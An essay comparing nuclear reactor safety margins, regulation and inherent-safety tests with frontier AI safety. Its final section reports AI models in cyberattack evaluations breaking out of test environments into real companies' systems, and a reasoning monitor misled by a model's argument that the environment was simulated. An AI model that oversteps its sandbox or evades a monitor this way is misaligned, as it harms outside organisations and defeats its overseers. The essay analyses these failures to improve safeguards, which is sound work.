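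This weakens the claim that thicker walls and extra pumps made nuclear power expensive, but it is weaker evidence against blaming regulation in general. If an inspector asks for new paperwork on every weld, or a rule changes when a plant is half built, the added cost appears as engineering hours, supervision and low productivity. Much of the effect of regulation is therefore likely to be in these soft costs, mixed with the effects of bad management.

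Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose much less in France, and fell in South Korea, so light-water reactors do not have to become more expensive as a country builds more of them. But these were "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction and so miss much of the cost of delay. Critics also questioned the South Korean figures, which came from the industry. Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel (2015) compared France with the United States and found that costs fell when the same firm built the same model again. This suggests that changing designs and requirements raised costs more than strictness itself did, though the United States had so much of both that it is hard to be sure.

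### When safety devices get in the way

Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) that some of the added equipment made plants less safe. To protect pipes from earthquakes, for instance, designers anchored them with shock absorbers called snubbers. An NRC inspector told them that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. Snubbers can fail, and they block access for inspection. They also hold pipes rigid, which adds stress whenever the pipes heat up or cool down. This happens at every startup and shutdown, whereas strong earthquakes are rare.

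Testing can also do harm. The owner of the St. Lucie plant in Florida offered to start its emergency diesel generators and let them idle whenever the power grid looked unreliable. The NRC's staff decided against requiring this because running the engines without a load could make them less reliable in a real emergency.

The NRC's inspectors also could not keep up with the growing list of rules. One section chief had been responsible for two construction sites with 7,500 workers between them, and said he could not have looked at even 1 percent of the work. After the Three Mile Island accident drew inspectors away to other tasks, NRC officials told Congress that they had completed only about 30 percent of the required inspections.

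Nichols and Wildavsky give examples but do not measure the net effect, so they do not show that reactors became more dangerous overall. Minor faults became rarer over the following years. But the NRC came to agree with some of their specific criticisms. One was that the heavy restraints that keep a broken pipe from whipping around can bind the pipe in normal use. In 1986 and 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let owners do without many of these restraints if they could show that a pipe would leak noticeably long before it broke.

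### Three billion dollars per life

Morone and Woodhouse reproduce a table of what various safety measures cost per life saved. The table lists seat belts at $80,000, emergency core cooling at $100,000, reactor containment buildings at $4 million and hydrogen recombiners, which combine hydrogen with oxygen to form water, at $3 billion. The hydrogen burn at Three Mile Island and the hydrogen explosions at Fukushima make the $3 billion figure look badly wrong.

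The hydrogen recombiners of the 1970s were designed for a different kind of accident from the one at Three Mile Island. The rules were based on a loss of coolant in which the emergency cooling worked. Very little of the cladding would then react with steam, and most of the hydrogen would build up over days or weeks, from corroding metal and from radiation splitting water. A typical recombiner handled about 100 cubic feet of gas a minute. The containment building at Three Mile Island held about 2 million cubic feet, so processing that volume once would have taken about two weeks. Most of the hydrogen there formed in under an hour, and it burned the same afternoon. In 2003 the NRC dropped the requirement for these recombiners because it had concluded that the accident they were designed for contributed little to the risk.

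Other equipment deals with the hydrogen from a damaged core. The Tennessee Valley Authority calculated that the containment at its Sequoyah plant would only narrowly survive a burn like the one at Three Mile Island, so it installed glow plugs to burn the gas off before much could collect. Some plants fill their containments with nitrogen. Many reactors outside the United States now have a newer type of recombiner that needs no power and is sized for a melting core. The table doesn't include any of this equipment, so it can't be used to judge whether the equipment is worth the money.

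Every cost-per-life figure also depends on the estimated odds of an accident, because it is the price of the device divided by the number of lives the device is expected to save. A $3 million device expected to save a thousandth of a life costs $3 billion per life. If the accident is really a hundred times more likely than estimated, the figure drops to $30 million. The table also counts only deaths, which leaves out abandoned land and cleanup, which cost almost a billion dollars at Three Mile Island.

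Morone and Woodhouse wanted the table to expose gross differences, and it can be accurate enough for that. Recombiners cost 37,500 times as much per life saved as seat belts, so even a hundredfold error would not change their order. Containment buildings cost 50 times as much per life saved as seat belts. An error could erase that difference, since the estimates of core melt frequency by Rasmussen's team and by Minarick and Kukielka differed by about the same factor.

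## Reactors designed so that the core cannot melt

The disputes over safety goals and hydrogen recombiners were all about reactors whose cores could melt. Morone and Woodhouse thought engineers might avoid much of the argument by building a reactor in which no credible series of failures leads to a melt. They named two candidates, a small helium-cooled reactor and PIUS, a Swedish design whose core sits in a pool of water.

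Engineers call a safety feature passive if it works without pumps, outside power or operators. They call it inherent if it comes from the reactor's materials and dimensions, so nothing has to switch on.

### How a core can cool itself

Stopping the chain reaction is easier than removing the decay heat that the fuel keeps producing afterward. Hot uranium captures more neutrons without splitting, and hot metal expands, which lets more neutrons escape from the core. With the right materials, these effects shut a reactor down as it overheats. In 1956 Edward Teller, Freeman Dyson and others used this kind of feedback in TRIGA, a research reactor meant to be safe for students to operate, and more than sixty went into service. A TRIGA produces so little power that its decay heat hardly matters, but a power reactor also needs a way for that heat to escape.

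The HTR-PM, a helium-cooled plant in China's Shandong province, solves this with large cores that produce little power for their size. Each of its two reactors is designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat. The fuel is a deep pile of graphite balls, each six centimeters across. According to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, each core produces about 3.2 megawatts per cubic meter, about a thirtieth as much as a pressurized-water reactor. It therefore fills about 78 cubic meters, while a pressurized-water core with twelve times the power would fill only about 31.

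By the fifth-root approximation, an HTR-PM reactor that had been running at its design power would still give off about 1.8 megawatts of heat one day after shutdown, compared with 22 megawatts for the 3,000-megawatt reactor. That is low enough for the heat to pass through the graphite and the vessel wall to an outside cooling system that needs no pumps. But if designers doubled every dimension of the core, it would produce eight times the heat and have only four times the surface to lose it through. They therefore have to add reactors of the same size to get more power.

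The fuel also tolerates much more heat than ordinary fuel. Each ball contains about 12,000 grains of uranium oxide, each coated in carbon and silicon carbide. The coatings hold in the fission products at temperatures up to about 1,620°C.

PIUS would have used ordinary light-water fuel, but its cooling circuit would have been permanently open to a pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Only a pressure balance maintained by the pumps would have kept the pool water out of the circuit. If the pumps stopped or the core overheated, the balance would fail and pool water would flow in, stop the chain reaction and carry off the decay heat. The pool had to be very large, because a reactor of 2,000 thermal megawatts gives off enough heat in its first week after shutdown to boil away about 3,000 tonnes of water.

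### Why nobody built them in the 1960s

Morone and Woodhouse pointed out that the idea of inherent safety was thirty years old, and blamed "organizational inertia" more than sound technical objections for its neglect. There was certainly inertia once utilities had committed to large light-water reactors. But PIUS dates only from the late 1970s, and there were other reasons to pass over the small gas-cooled design.

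Cost was one drawback of reactors like the HTR-PM's. Matching the output of a 3,000-megawatt light-water reactor would take twelve of them, with about thirty times the total core volume. Utilities in the 1960s chose plants by price per kilowatt, and the light-water reactor's compactness helped keep that price down. That compactness had also suited the reactor to submarines, but it made decay heat harder to remove.

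Another reason was that until 1966 the AEC expected containment buildings to hold even if the core melted, so a utility that paid extra for a core that could not melt would have gained little. By the time the AEC changed its mind, dozens of large reactors were on order.

Designers also enlarged gas-cooled reactors before they saw the advantage of keeping them small. Fort St. Vrain, which a Colorado utility ordered in 1965, was a 330-megawatt plant that relied on forced cooling. Water repeatedly leaked into its helium, and the plant closed in 1989. Germany went from an experimental reactor of 13 electrical megawatts to one of 300, which also closed in 1989 after the equivalent of 423 days at full power, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German nuclear safety institute GRS. GRS traces the Shidaowan reactor, the HTR-PM, to a later German design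 for small modules that Germany never built.

Skeptics in the 1980s doubted that such reactors could be economical. The HTR-PM is some evidence for their view, since it took about eleven years to build and its electricity costs about 20 percent more than that of China's pressurized-water plants. But that difference is modest for the first plant of its kind, and its designers expect mass production to eliminate it.

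### The EBR-II tests, April 1986

On April 3, 1986, Argonne National Laboratory tested inherent safety on Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) at the remote Idaho station. Critics had long objected that nobody could run such a test without risking serious damage to a reactor. EBR-II produced 62.5 megawatts of heat and used metal fuel. Its core and main pumps sat in a large tank of liquid sodium.

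In the first test, engineers cut electricity to the main pumps while the reactor was at full power and blocked the emergency shutdown that would normally have followed. The pumps coasted to a stop in about 95 seconds. The core heated up and expanded, and its power fell to the level of decay heat without any control rod moving. Argonne National Laboratory's *EBR-II Transient Test Database* records no sign of fuel failure.

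The safety margin was smaller than this suggests. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) gives a predicted peak of 802°C for the hottest cladding, allowing for uncertainty, compared with a normal limit of 715°C for such events. The team had raised the limit after heating fuel in furnaces and deliberately running one fuel assembly hot in the reactor until it failed. When engineers made the pumps take five minutes to stop, the predicted peak was no higher than 672°C. A designer can make pumps take longer to stop by giving them more inertia.

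In the second test, the engineers left the main pumps running but stopped the sodium loop that carried heat away toward the steam system. They could predict the result with simple arithmetic. Reducing the power from full to zero cools the fuel, which adds 0.30 units to the reactor's tendency to sustain a chain reaction. Each degree Celsius of warming in the incoming sodium subtracts about 0.0072 units. The reactor should therefore shut down once the sodium has warmed by

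0.30 ÷ 0.0072 ≈ 42°C

The actual rise was about 45°C, according to *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant*.

The engineers worked up to full power gradually. They ran nineteen loss-of-flow tests, starting at a sixth of full power, and compared the measurements with their predictions before going further. The results are much more convincing because the engineers tested their predictions in stages instead of relying on extrapolation. *The Integral Fast Reactor* (Till, 1987) contrasts these results with the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor, twenty-three days after the full-power tests.

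Still, the engineers kept some protection. The reactor would have shut down automatically if the core had become too hot, a safeguard they needed in case both pumps stopped abruptly at high power. They also disconnected the motors that withdraw the control rods, because the feedback might not have been strong enough to offset a rod moving out by mistake. A small auxiliary pump kept running on a battery during the loss-of-flow test.

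The result also depends on the fuel. Metal fuel conducts heat well, so it doesn't run much hotter than the sodium around it. Uranium oxide runs much hotter and cools a great deal as the power falls, and that cooling pushes the chain reaction back up. Planchon and colleagues so expected large oxide-fueled reactors to do much worse in the same accidents. The tests also didn't cover a sodium fire or a blockage in a single fuel assembly, like the one that melted fuel at Fermi.

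### The HTR-PM tests, 2023

Chinese researchers tested the HTR-PM's reactors one at a time in August and September 2023, each running at 200 thermal megawatts. They switched off the power supply completely. The helium blowers and water pumps stopped, and the researchers closed off the steam generators, through which the core normally loses heat. No emergency cooling started. NucNet reports that temperatures stabilized within 36 hours.

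This was the first such demonstration on commercial-scale reactors, but the conditions were gentler than the headlines implied. The shutdown rods went in, so the tests did not show that the chain reaction would stop without them. Decay heat would have been a quarter higher at the full design power of 250 megawatts. The operators also kept the helium pressure under control to protect equipment. Pressurized helium helps carry heat around the core, and a leak would leave much less of it. GRS says simple calculations show that passive cooling would be enough in that case too, which is plausible, but these tests did not demonstrate it.

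A Japanese experiment filled one of these gaps. On March 27, 2024, researchers stopped the gas circulators of a 30-megawatt helium-cooled reactor at full power, without inserting the control rods. The chain reaction died down by itself, and the fuel stayed below 1,600°C, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). But the reactor had less than an eighth the power of one HTR-PM module, and the cooling system around its vessel was still running. Researchers have tested the loss of both the circulators and that cooling system only at 9 megawatts.

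None of these experiments tested what happens if air or water gets into the core. The water in the HTR-PM's steam generators is at higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could push water toward the fuel. Water strengthens the chain reaction, corrodes graphite and can raise the pressure enough to open the safety valves. Air also corrodes graphite, although GRS thinks a serious inflow would require two leaks at once. GRS recommends describing the HTR-PM as a reactor with inherently safe characteristics rather than an inherently safe reactor.

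The old question of which accidents are credible therefore remains, although the list is shorter and there is more time to respond. These are real improvements, but they do not fully end the safety dispute as Morone and Woodhouse hoped.

### Less distance and no containment building

Because of these properties, American developers want to build closer to towns, with smaller emergency zones and no conventional containment building. The NRC had accepted much of this in principle before the recent push for speed. In 2018 its commissioners agreed that reactors not cooled by water could rely on "functional containment", a set of barriers that may include the coatings on the fuel. In 2022 they approved a way to shrink the area around an advanced reactor where the NRC checks population density. A 2023 rule allowed the emergency planning zone, which usually extends about ten miles, to end at the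 plant's fence if the calculated dose beyond the fence was below 1 rem over four days.

There is a good case for this, because the AEC set its 1962 distances for reactors with far more fission products and much faster accidents. A sealed steel shell is also less useful around a helium-cooled reactor. After a leak, the shell would trap hot gas under pressure, whereas the HTR-PM's building lets the first, mostly clean helium out through filters, so little pressure would remain to drive out any later release.

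But all three concessions depend on a calculated dose, and the calculation starts from a list of accidents. A containment building can help even if the list is wrong. The fuel coating, which replaces the building as a barrier, is also vulnerable to common-cause failure. One HTR-PM reactor contains about 420,000 fuel balls holding about five billion coated grains, and a manufacturing fault could weaken millions of grains at once.

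Political pressure on the NRC then increased. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and ordered a rewrite of the NRC's regulations. One stated reason was to supply electricity to industries such as AI. By July 2026, the agency had a 553-page proposal to change how it licenses reactors (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

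The first major reactor rule that the NRC finalized under the order, in October 2026, was narrower. It lets companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorized. It applies under both the older regulations and Part 53, a newer set for reactors of any type. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. That condition is sensible, but its value will depend on how hard NRC staff look for differences the applicant has missed.

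A change the NRC announced in November 2026 is more worrying. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This would spare the committee much routine work. But the committee was reviewing Dresden 3, a copy of a plant it had already approved, when it began asking in 1966 what a melted core would do. The new rule still lets the committee take up emerging safety issues, but only after someone has noticed them.

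### Four reactors by the Fourth of July

Executive Order 14301, also from May 2025, created a separate route for test reactors. It directed the Department of Energy to authorize at least three, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by July 4, 2026. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first to succeed, in Idaho in early June, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for US microreactor under DOE programme* (2026). Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy followed, and the Department of Energy (2026) declared the goal met. Aalo Atomics started a fourth reactor early on July 4.

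At least three of the four did this at zero power. In *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality* (Patel, 2026), the director of Idaho National Laboratory explained that the Mark-0's chain reaction released essentially no measurable energy. Such a test is a normal first step that checks the designers' calculations of the chain reaction. But a reactor that has never run at power has almost no fission products or decay heat, so these tests could not show whether the cores can cool themselves.

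The Breakthrough Institute's *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* makes a strong case for building small test reactors anyway. The institute, which favors nuclear power, wants prototypes with many instruments and wide margins, so that developers can test them hard and learn from the results. Later commercial plants might lack the prototype's sealed containment building and be ten times larger, so the NRC should start from the Department of Energy's safety review but re-examine it.

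The institute objected to the schedule. The executive order set the date before the department had issued guidance or chosen companies. The department also promised to review major safety documents in 45 days, although it had lost many of its experienced staff. Kairos Power, X-energy and TerraPower, three of the most established developers, did not take part because they were already seeking NRC licenses for commercial plants.

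Taylor Dotson, in an exchange with Thomas Hochman, worried that even "small" reactors were going into plants of hundreds of megawatts before anyone had learned from them. He wanted to start with much smaller units for places such as hospitals and military bases. Hochman answered that the country had started up one reactor in twenty-five years, so it first had to show it could have a nuclear industry at all. That is a fair reason to build something soon, but a small plant would serve that purpose too. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 2021 that the Department of Energy should suspend its funding for commercial demonstrations until the NRC had decided which new designs needed full-scale prototype tests.

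How much this matters depends on the design. X-energy's planned plant in Texas would use four helium-cooled reactors of 200 thermal megawatts each, the same power at which researchers tested the HTR-PM. TerraPower's sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming would have one reactor of 840 megawatts, more than thirteen times the power of EBR-II. Planchon and colleagues calculated that metal-fueled reactors of any size should respond similarly, and TerraPower can draw on experience with other sodium-cooled reactors. Even so, the Wyoming design relies more on extrapolation, and it too would use functional containment.

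The NRC could require a sealed building and a more remote site for each type of reactor until the first plants of that type have run at full power and repeated the loss-of-cooling tests. This would make the first plants more expensive, perhaps too expensive for some developers without public money. But the NRC can drop the requirement for later plants if the tests go well, while an owner can hardly move a finished reactor or put a pressure-tight building around it.

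## Margins against the worst case in frontier AI

Frontier AI developers also have to test their models before anyone knows everything the models can do. A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on text and practice tasks. Many developers keep the file on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Current models also work as agents, pursuing a goal for hours by writing and running code and using other software. The main fears are that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, that it will break into important computer systems, or that it will undermine the people supervising it.

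Most nuclear safeguards have some counterpart in frontier AI. The oldest is keeping dangerous tests away from the public, and in the summer of 2026 it emerged that this safeguard had failed at two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Tests that reached real companies

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nine days later, Anthropic published the results of a search of its own records in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found that models had broken into the real systems of three outside organizations in six of 141,006 test runs.

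In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic uses these tests to learn before release how dangerous a model is, so it runs them without the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were told they had no internet access. But they did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

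In one exercise, a fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, a model that could not reach its intended target attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In a third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

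In September, Anthropic revised this account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its first search had missed some records, including those of a fourth incident in January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of the exercise. It now concluded that this reasoning was biased toward finishing the task, and that the models had been reckless.

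The evidence for the new view came from experiments in which researchers restarted the run with the malicious package from various points and changed what the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of such a test, the same model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

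A regulator in 1950 would have asked what would still protect the public if everything else failed. In these tests, only one network setting would have. Anthropic conceded much the same in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), writing that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Teller's committee would probably have wanted such tests run on machines with no physical link to the outside, the closest equivalent in computing to testing reactors in the Idaho desert.

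A nuclear regulator in 1980 would have looked harder at the instructions, which said the models had no internet access. Like the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island, that statement reflected what the designers intended, and nobody had checked it against the network. The regulator would also have asked about earlier warnings. The January incident went unnoticed until August, so nobody could use it to prevent the later incidents.

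### Isolation and containment

Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyberattack tests in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with no internet access by default. It also asks them to check the connections before every evaluation and, under close supervision, have the model look for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI describes similar changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It has designed its network controls so that a model that breaks through one still cannot reach the internet.

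A sandbox is more like a containment building than like distance. Distance gives some protection however an accident unfolds, but a sandbox has to withstand whatever the model tries, and OpenAI's sealed sandbox did not. Physically disconnecting the computers would be closer to remote siting, but it would have the same drawback, because a commercial model has to reach its customers, whose computers are among the things it could harm. A test can run on a disconnected machine because it only has to produce information, though some tests need the internet. In a separate incident reported in August, an Anthropic model took unauthorized actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given it access.

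For models on sale, developers therefore rely on containment. Anthropic's policy history (2026) lists its 2024 plans for four layers: limiting who could use a model with reduced safeguards, filtering requests and answers in real time, analyzing them more slowly afterward, and responding quickly when someone found a way around the filters. Developers also have to protect the weights from theft, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filters.

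### The European safety margin

The AEC assigned a number to every assumption when it calculated how far a reactor should be from a city. The European Union now requires a margin for frontier AI but lets the developer choose its size. The rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice that developers can sign to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

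A developer that signs the code first identifies the large-scale risks its model could pose. For each one it normally defines tiers of capability, which have to be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

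- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been wrong before.
- People may get around the safeguards, or the model itself may.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's dangerous tier starts at 60 percent on some test, and its model scores 45. The developer thinks better prompting might add 5 points and new software tools another 8, and past assessments of this kind have been wrong by about 4. Adding all three to the score gives 62, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. If the developer then relies on filters to make the risk acceptable, it also has to allow for people evading them.

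Engineers allow for uncertainty about decay heat in much the same way, but they know the size of that uncertainty from a long record of measurement. The AI developer has to estimate the 5, the 8 and the 4 itself, and has a commercial interest in small estimates.

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. Before a model goes on the market, the developer has to give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, details the margins and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement is good because it makes the developer state its assumptions where someone else can check them. But the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and under the code it does not have to wait for the office's approval.

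Anthropic tried to set a numerical margin in its first safety policy, from 2023. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still about a sixfold scale-up short of a dangerous capability. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic was right to admit this, but one of the few numerical margins in the industry had failed because nobody could measure it.

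### Thresholds at two developers

Anthropic and OpenAI both tie their safeguards to what a model can do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as dangerous | Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons; replacing scarce experts in making new ones; being in a position to carry out serious sabotage; automating research, above all AI research | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack, or AI self-improvement |
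| What should follow | A strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely | At High, no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Example of a precise test | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help |

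None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, although its models have reached real companies in such attacks. This is defensible because the policy covers only catastrophes and these incidents did limited damage. But nuclear regulators before 1979 similarly focused on large pipe breaks, even though smaller failures were more common and could reveal weaknesses in the whole system.

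OpenAI's cyberattack threshold was first seriously tested in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. It tightened its security and paused any work with Astra that did not yet comply. Acting before confirming that a model has reached a threshold provides a safety margin that does not depend on a precise estimate of the model's capability.

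OpenAI was less well prepared for what came next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI says it defined many of the stronger security requirements only in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The AEC had similarly approved large reactors before it knew what emergency cooling they would need.

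### Several layers and one bad argument

Redundancy helps only if the layers fail for different reasons. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably, and the filters on one of Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the malicious package. That monitor is itself an AI model, and it accepted the reasoning that the whole environment was simulated and nobody could be hurt.

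This is a common-cause failure, because the same false argument justified the attack and disabled the check on it. More monitors of the same kind would add little protection, just as a third pump adds little if one maintenance mistake can disable them all. A monitor of network traffic alone would be more independent, because it would record an internet connection whatever the model wrote about it. Anthropic now asks testers to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions.

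An emergency shutdown is simpler for a model than for a reactor, which keeps producing decay heat after it shuts down. A model does nothing more once its computers stop. In August, OpenAI described a procedure in which it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a better default than at Three Mile Island, where engineers dismissed alarming temperature readings as faulty.

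The whole process can take an hour, about as long as the malicious package was online. Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so an alarm at the first suspicious step would usually have left enough time. Anthropic has also built a system that blocks a suspicious action before it runs. But stopping a model does not retrieve stolen passwords or remove software that other people have already installed.

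OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The nuclear industry strongly resisted the emergency cooling limits of 1971, which threatened to cut the output of two Florida reactors by 7 or 8 percent.

### Who has to make the argument

The AEC required a company to show "reasonable assurance" of safety before it could start building a reactor. Some AI researchers want a similar rule, called affirmative safety, under which a developer would have to show that certain risks stay below set levels. The developer could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants.

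In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed several kinds of argument for an AI safety case. A developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Anthropic's policy lists similar evidence for models that might sabotage their developer's work.

The main claim of a safety case for the 2026 tests might have been that they could not harm outsiders. The first argument could not be used, because the tests were meant to measure how well the models could attack. The second depended on the machines being offline, which nobody had verified. The third would have failed too, since Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Writing the safety case would have shown how much depended on the network setting, but it would have prevented the incidents only if someone had checked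 that setting.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe. AI safety cases have a further problem that nuclear regulators never faced. Anthropic warns that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they might also be able to manipulate the evidence.

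At present, Anthropic does not fully accept the burden of proof. Its strong arguments are recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its chief executive and another company official ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The first version of the policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Under the current version, Anthropic firmly commits to delay when it has a clear lead in highly capable models.

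Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it is mainly an argument for placing the burden of proof on every developer by law. The Atomic Energy Commission's licensing rules did that for reactors, so no utility had to choose between safety and keeping up with its competitors.

### A risk estimate in bands

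Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, tried to adapt to AI the method Rasmussen's team used for reactors. Assessors start with a model's abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They then trace paths from these to possible harm, and from harm back to its possible causes. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.

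One of their examples is a model that gains unauthorized access to sensitive information. The 2026 incidents make it possible to work through a small part of such an assessment. In the table below, the figures in the second row are based on data and the rest are invented.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack test runs in a year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a run attacks an outside system | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
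| Chance that such an attack causes a catastrophe | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Catastrophes per year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The range in the second row includes the rate from Anthropic's first search, 6 runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The product of the high estimates is 10,000 times the product of the low ones. The third row alone spans a factor of 100, and counting more small incidents would not narrow it much.

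Even the second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the six runs repeated one exercise and all six used test environments from the same firm. The runs are closer to one mistake than to six independent events. A better network setup could cut the rate sharply, while a more capable model could make each remaining attack more dangerous.

A deeper problem, which Wisakanto and colleagues identify, is that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power plant into pumps and valves. A model can also search for weaknesses that its designers missed, which steam in a containment building cannot do.

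The method is still useful because it makes assessors write down assumptions they might otherwise leave unstated, such as that a test machine is offline, and shows which unknown matters most. But a range of one in 10 million to one in 1,000 is too wide to justify leaving out a safeguard.

### How far the comparison goes

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz describes the work on domestic regulation as relatively new and quite optimistic that AI can build on proven methods.

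Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with countless uses, that it changes quickly and that private companies dominate it. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts and shows which policies will not work. That is convincing for the design of institutions but less so for the size of a margin, which depends on how the harm happens.

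The AEC did not know how likely a core melt was, but it knew roughly how much radioactive material a core contained. That put an upper limit on the release, and physicists could estimate the dose at a given distance. Nobody has a similar limit for the harm AI could do. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which has killed about 7 million people by official counts. That is about 140,000 times SB 53's threshold of 50 people.

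These figures specify how bad an outcome would have to be, but they do not describe an accident. Regulators could design a containment building because the maximum credible accident gave them a pressure, a temperature and an amount of iodine. A capability threshold does not give a developer equivalent quantities for deciding how strong a filter or sandbox should be.

Testing is also less conclusive for AI models than for reactors. When engineers at EBR-II cut power to the pumps, the sodium and the metal fuel behaved as they would have in a real accident, but a model's behavior can depend on whether it treats a situation as real. In Anthropic's simulated replications, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might conclude that it is also simulated, as the earlier model did. Anthropic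 is cautious about what these results show.

On the other hand, researchers can restart a model at the same point hundreds of times and change one detail, and they can search millions of records for similar cases. Nobody could study a core melt this way. Frontier AI developers should therefore be able to learn from small failures much faster than the nuclear industry did, provided they look for them.

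Safety margins are harder to set against misuse than against accidents. A stronger containment wall protects against a wide range of accident pressures, but someone attacking a filter looks for a request it does not catch and can then share it with others. A filter that has withstood a thousand attempts may still fail against a new method. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

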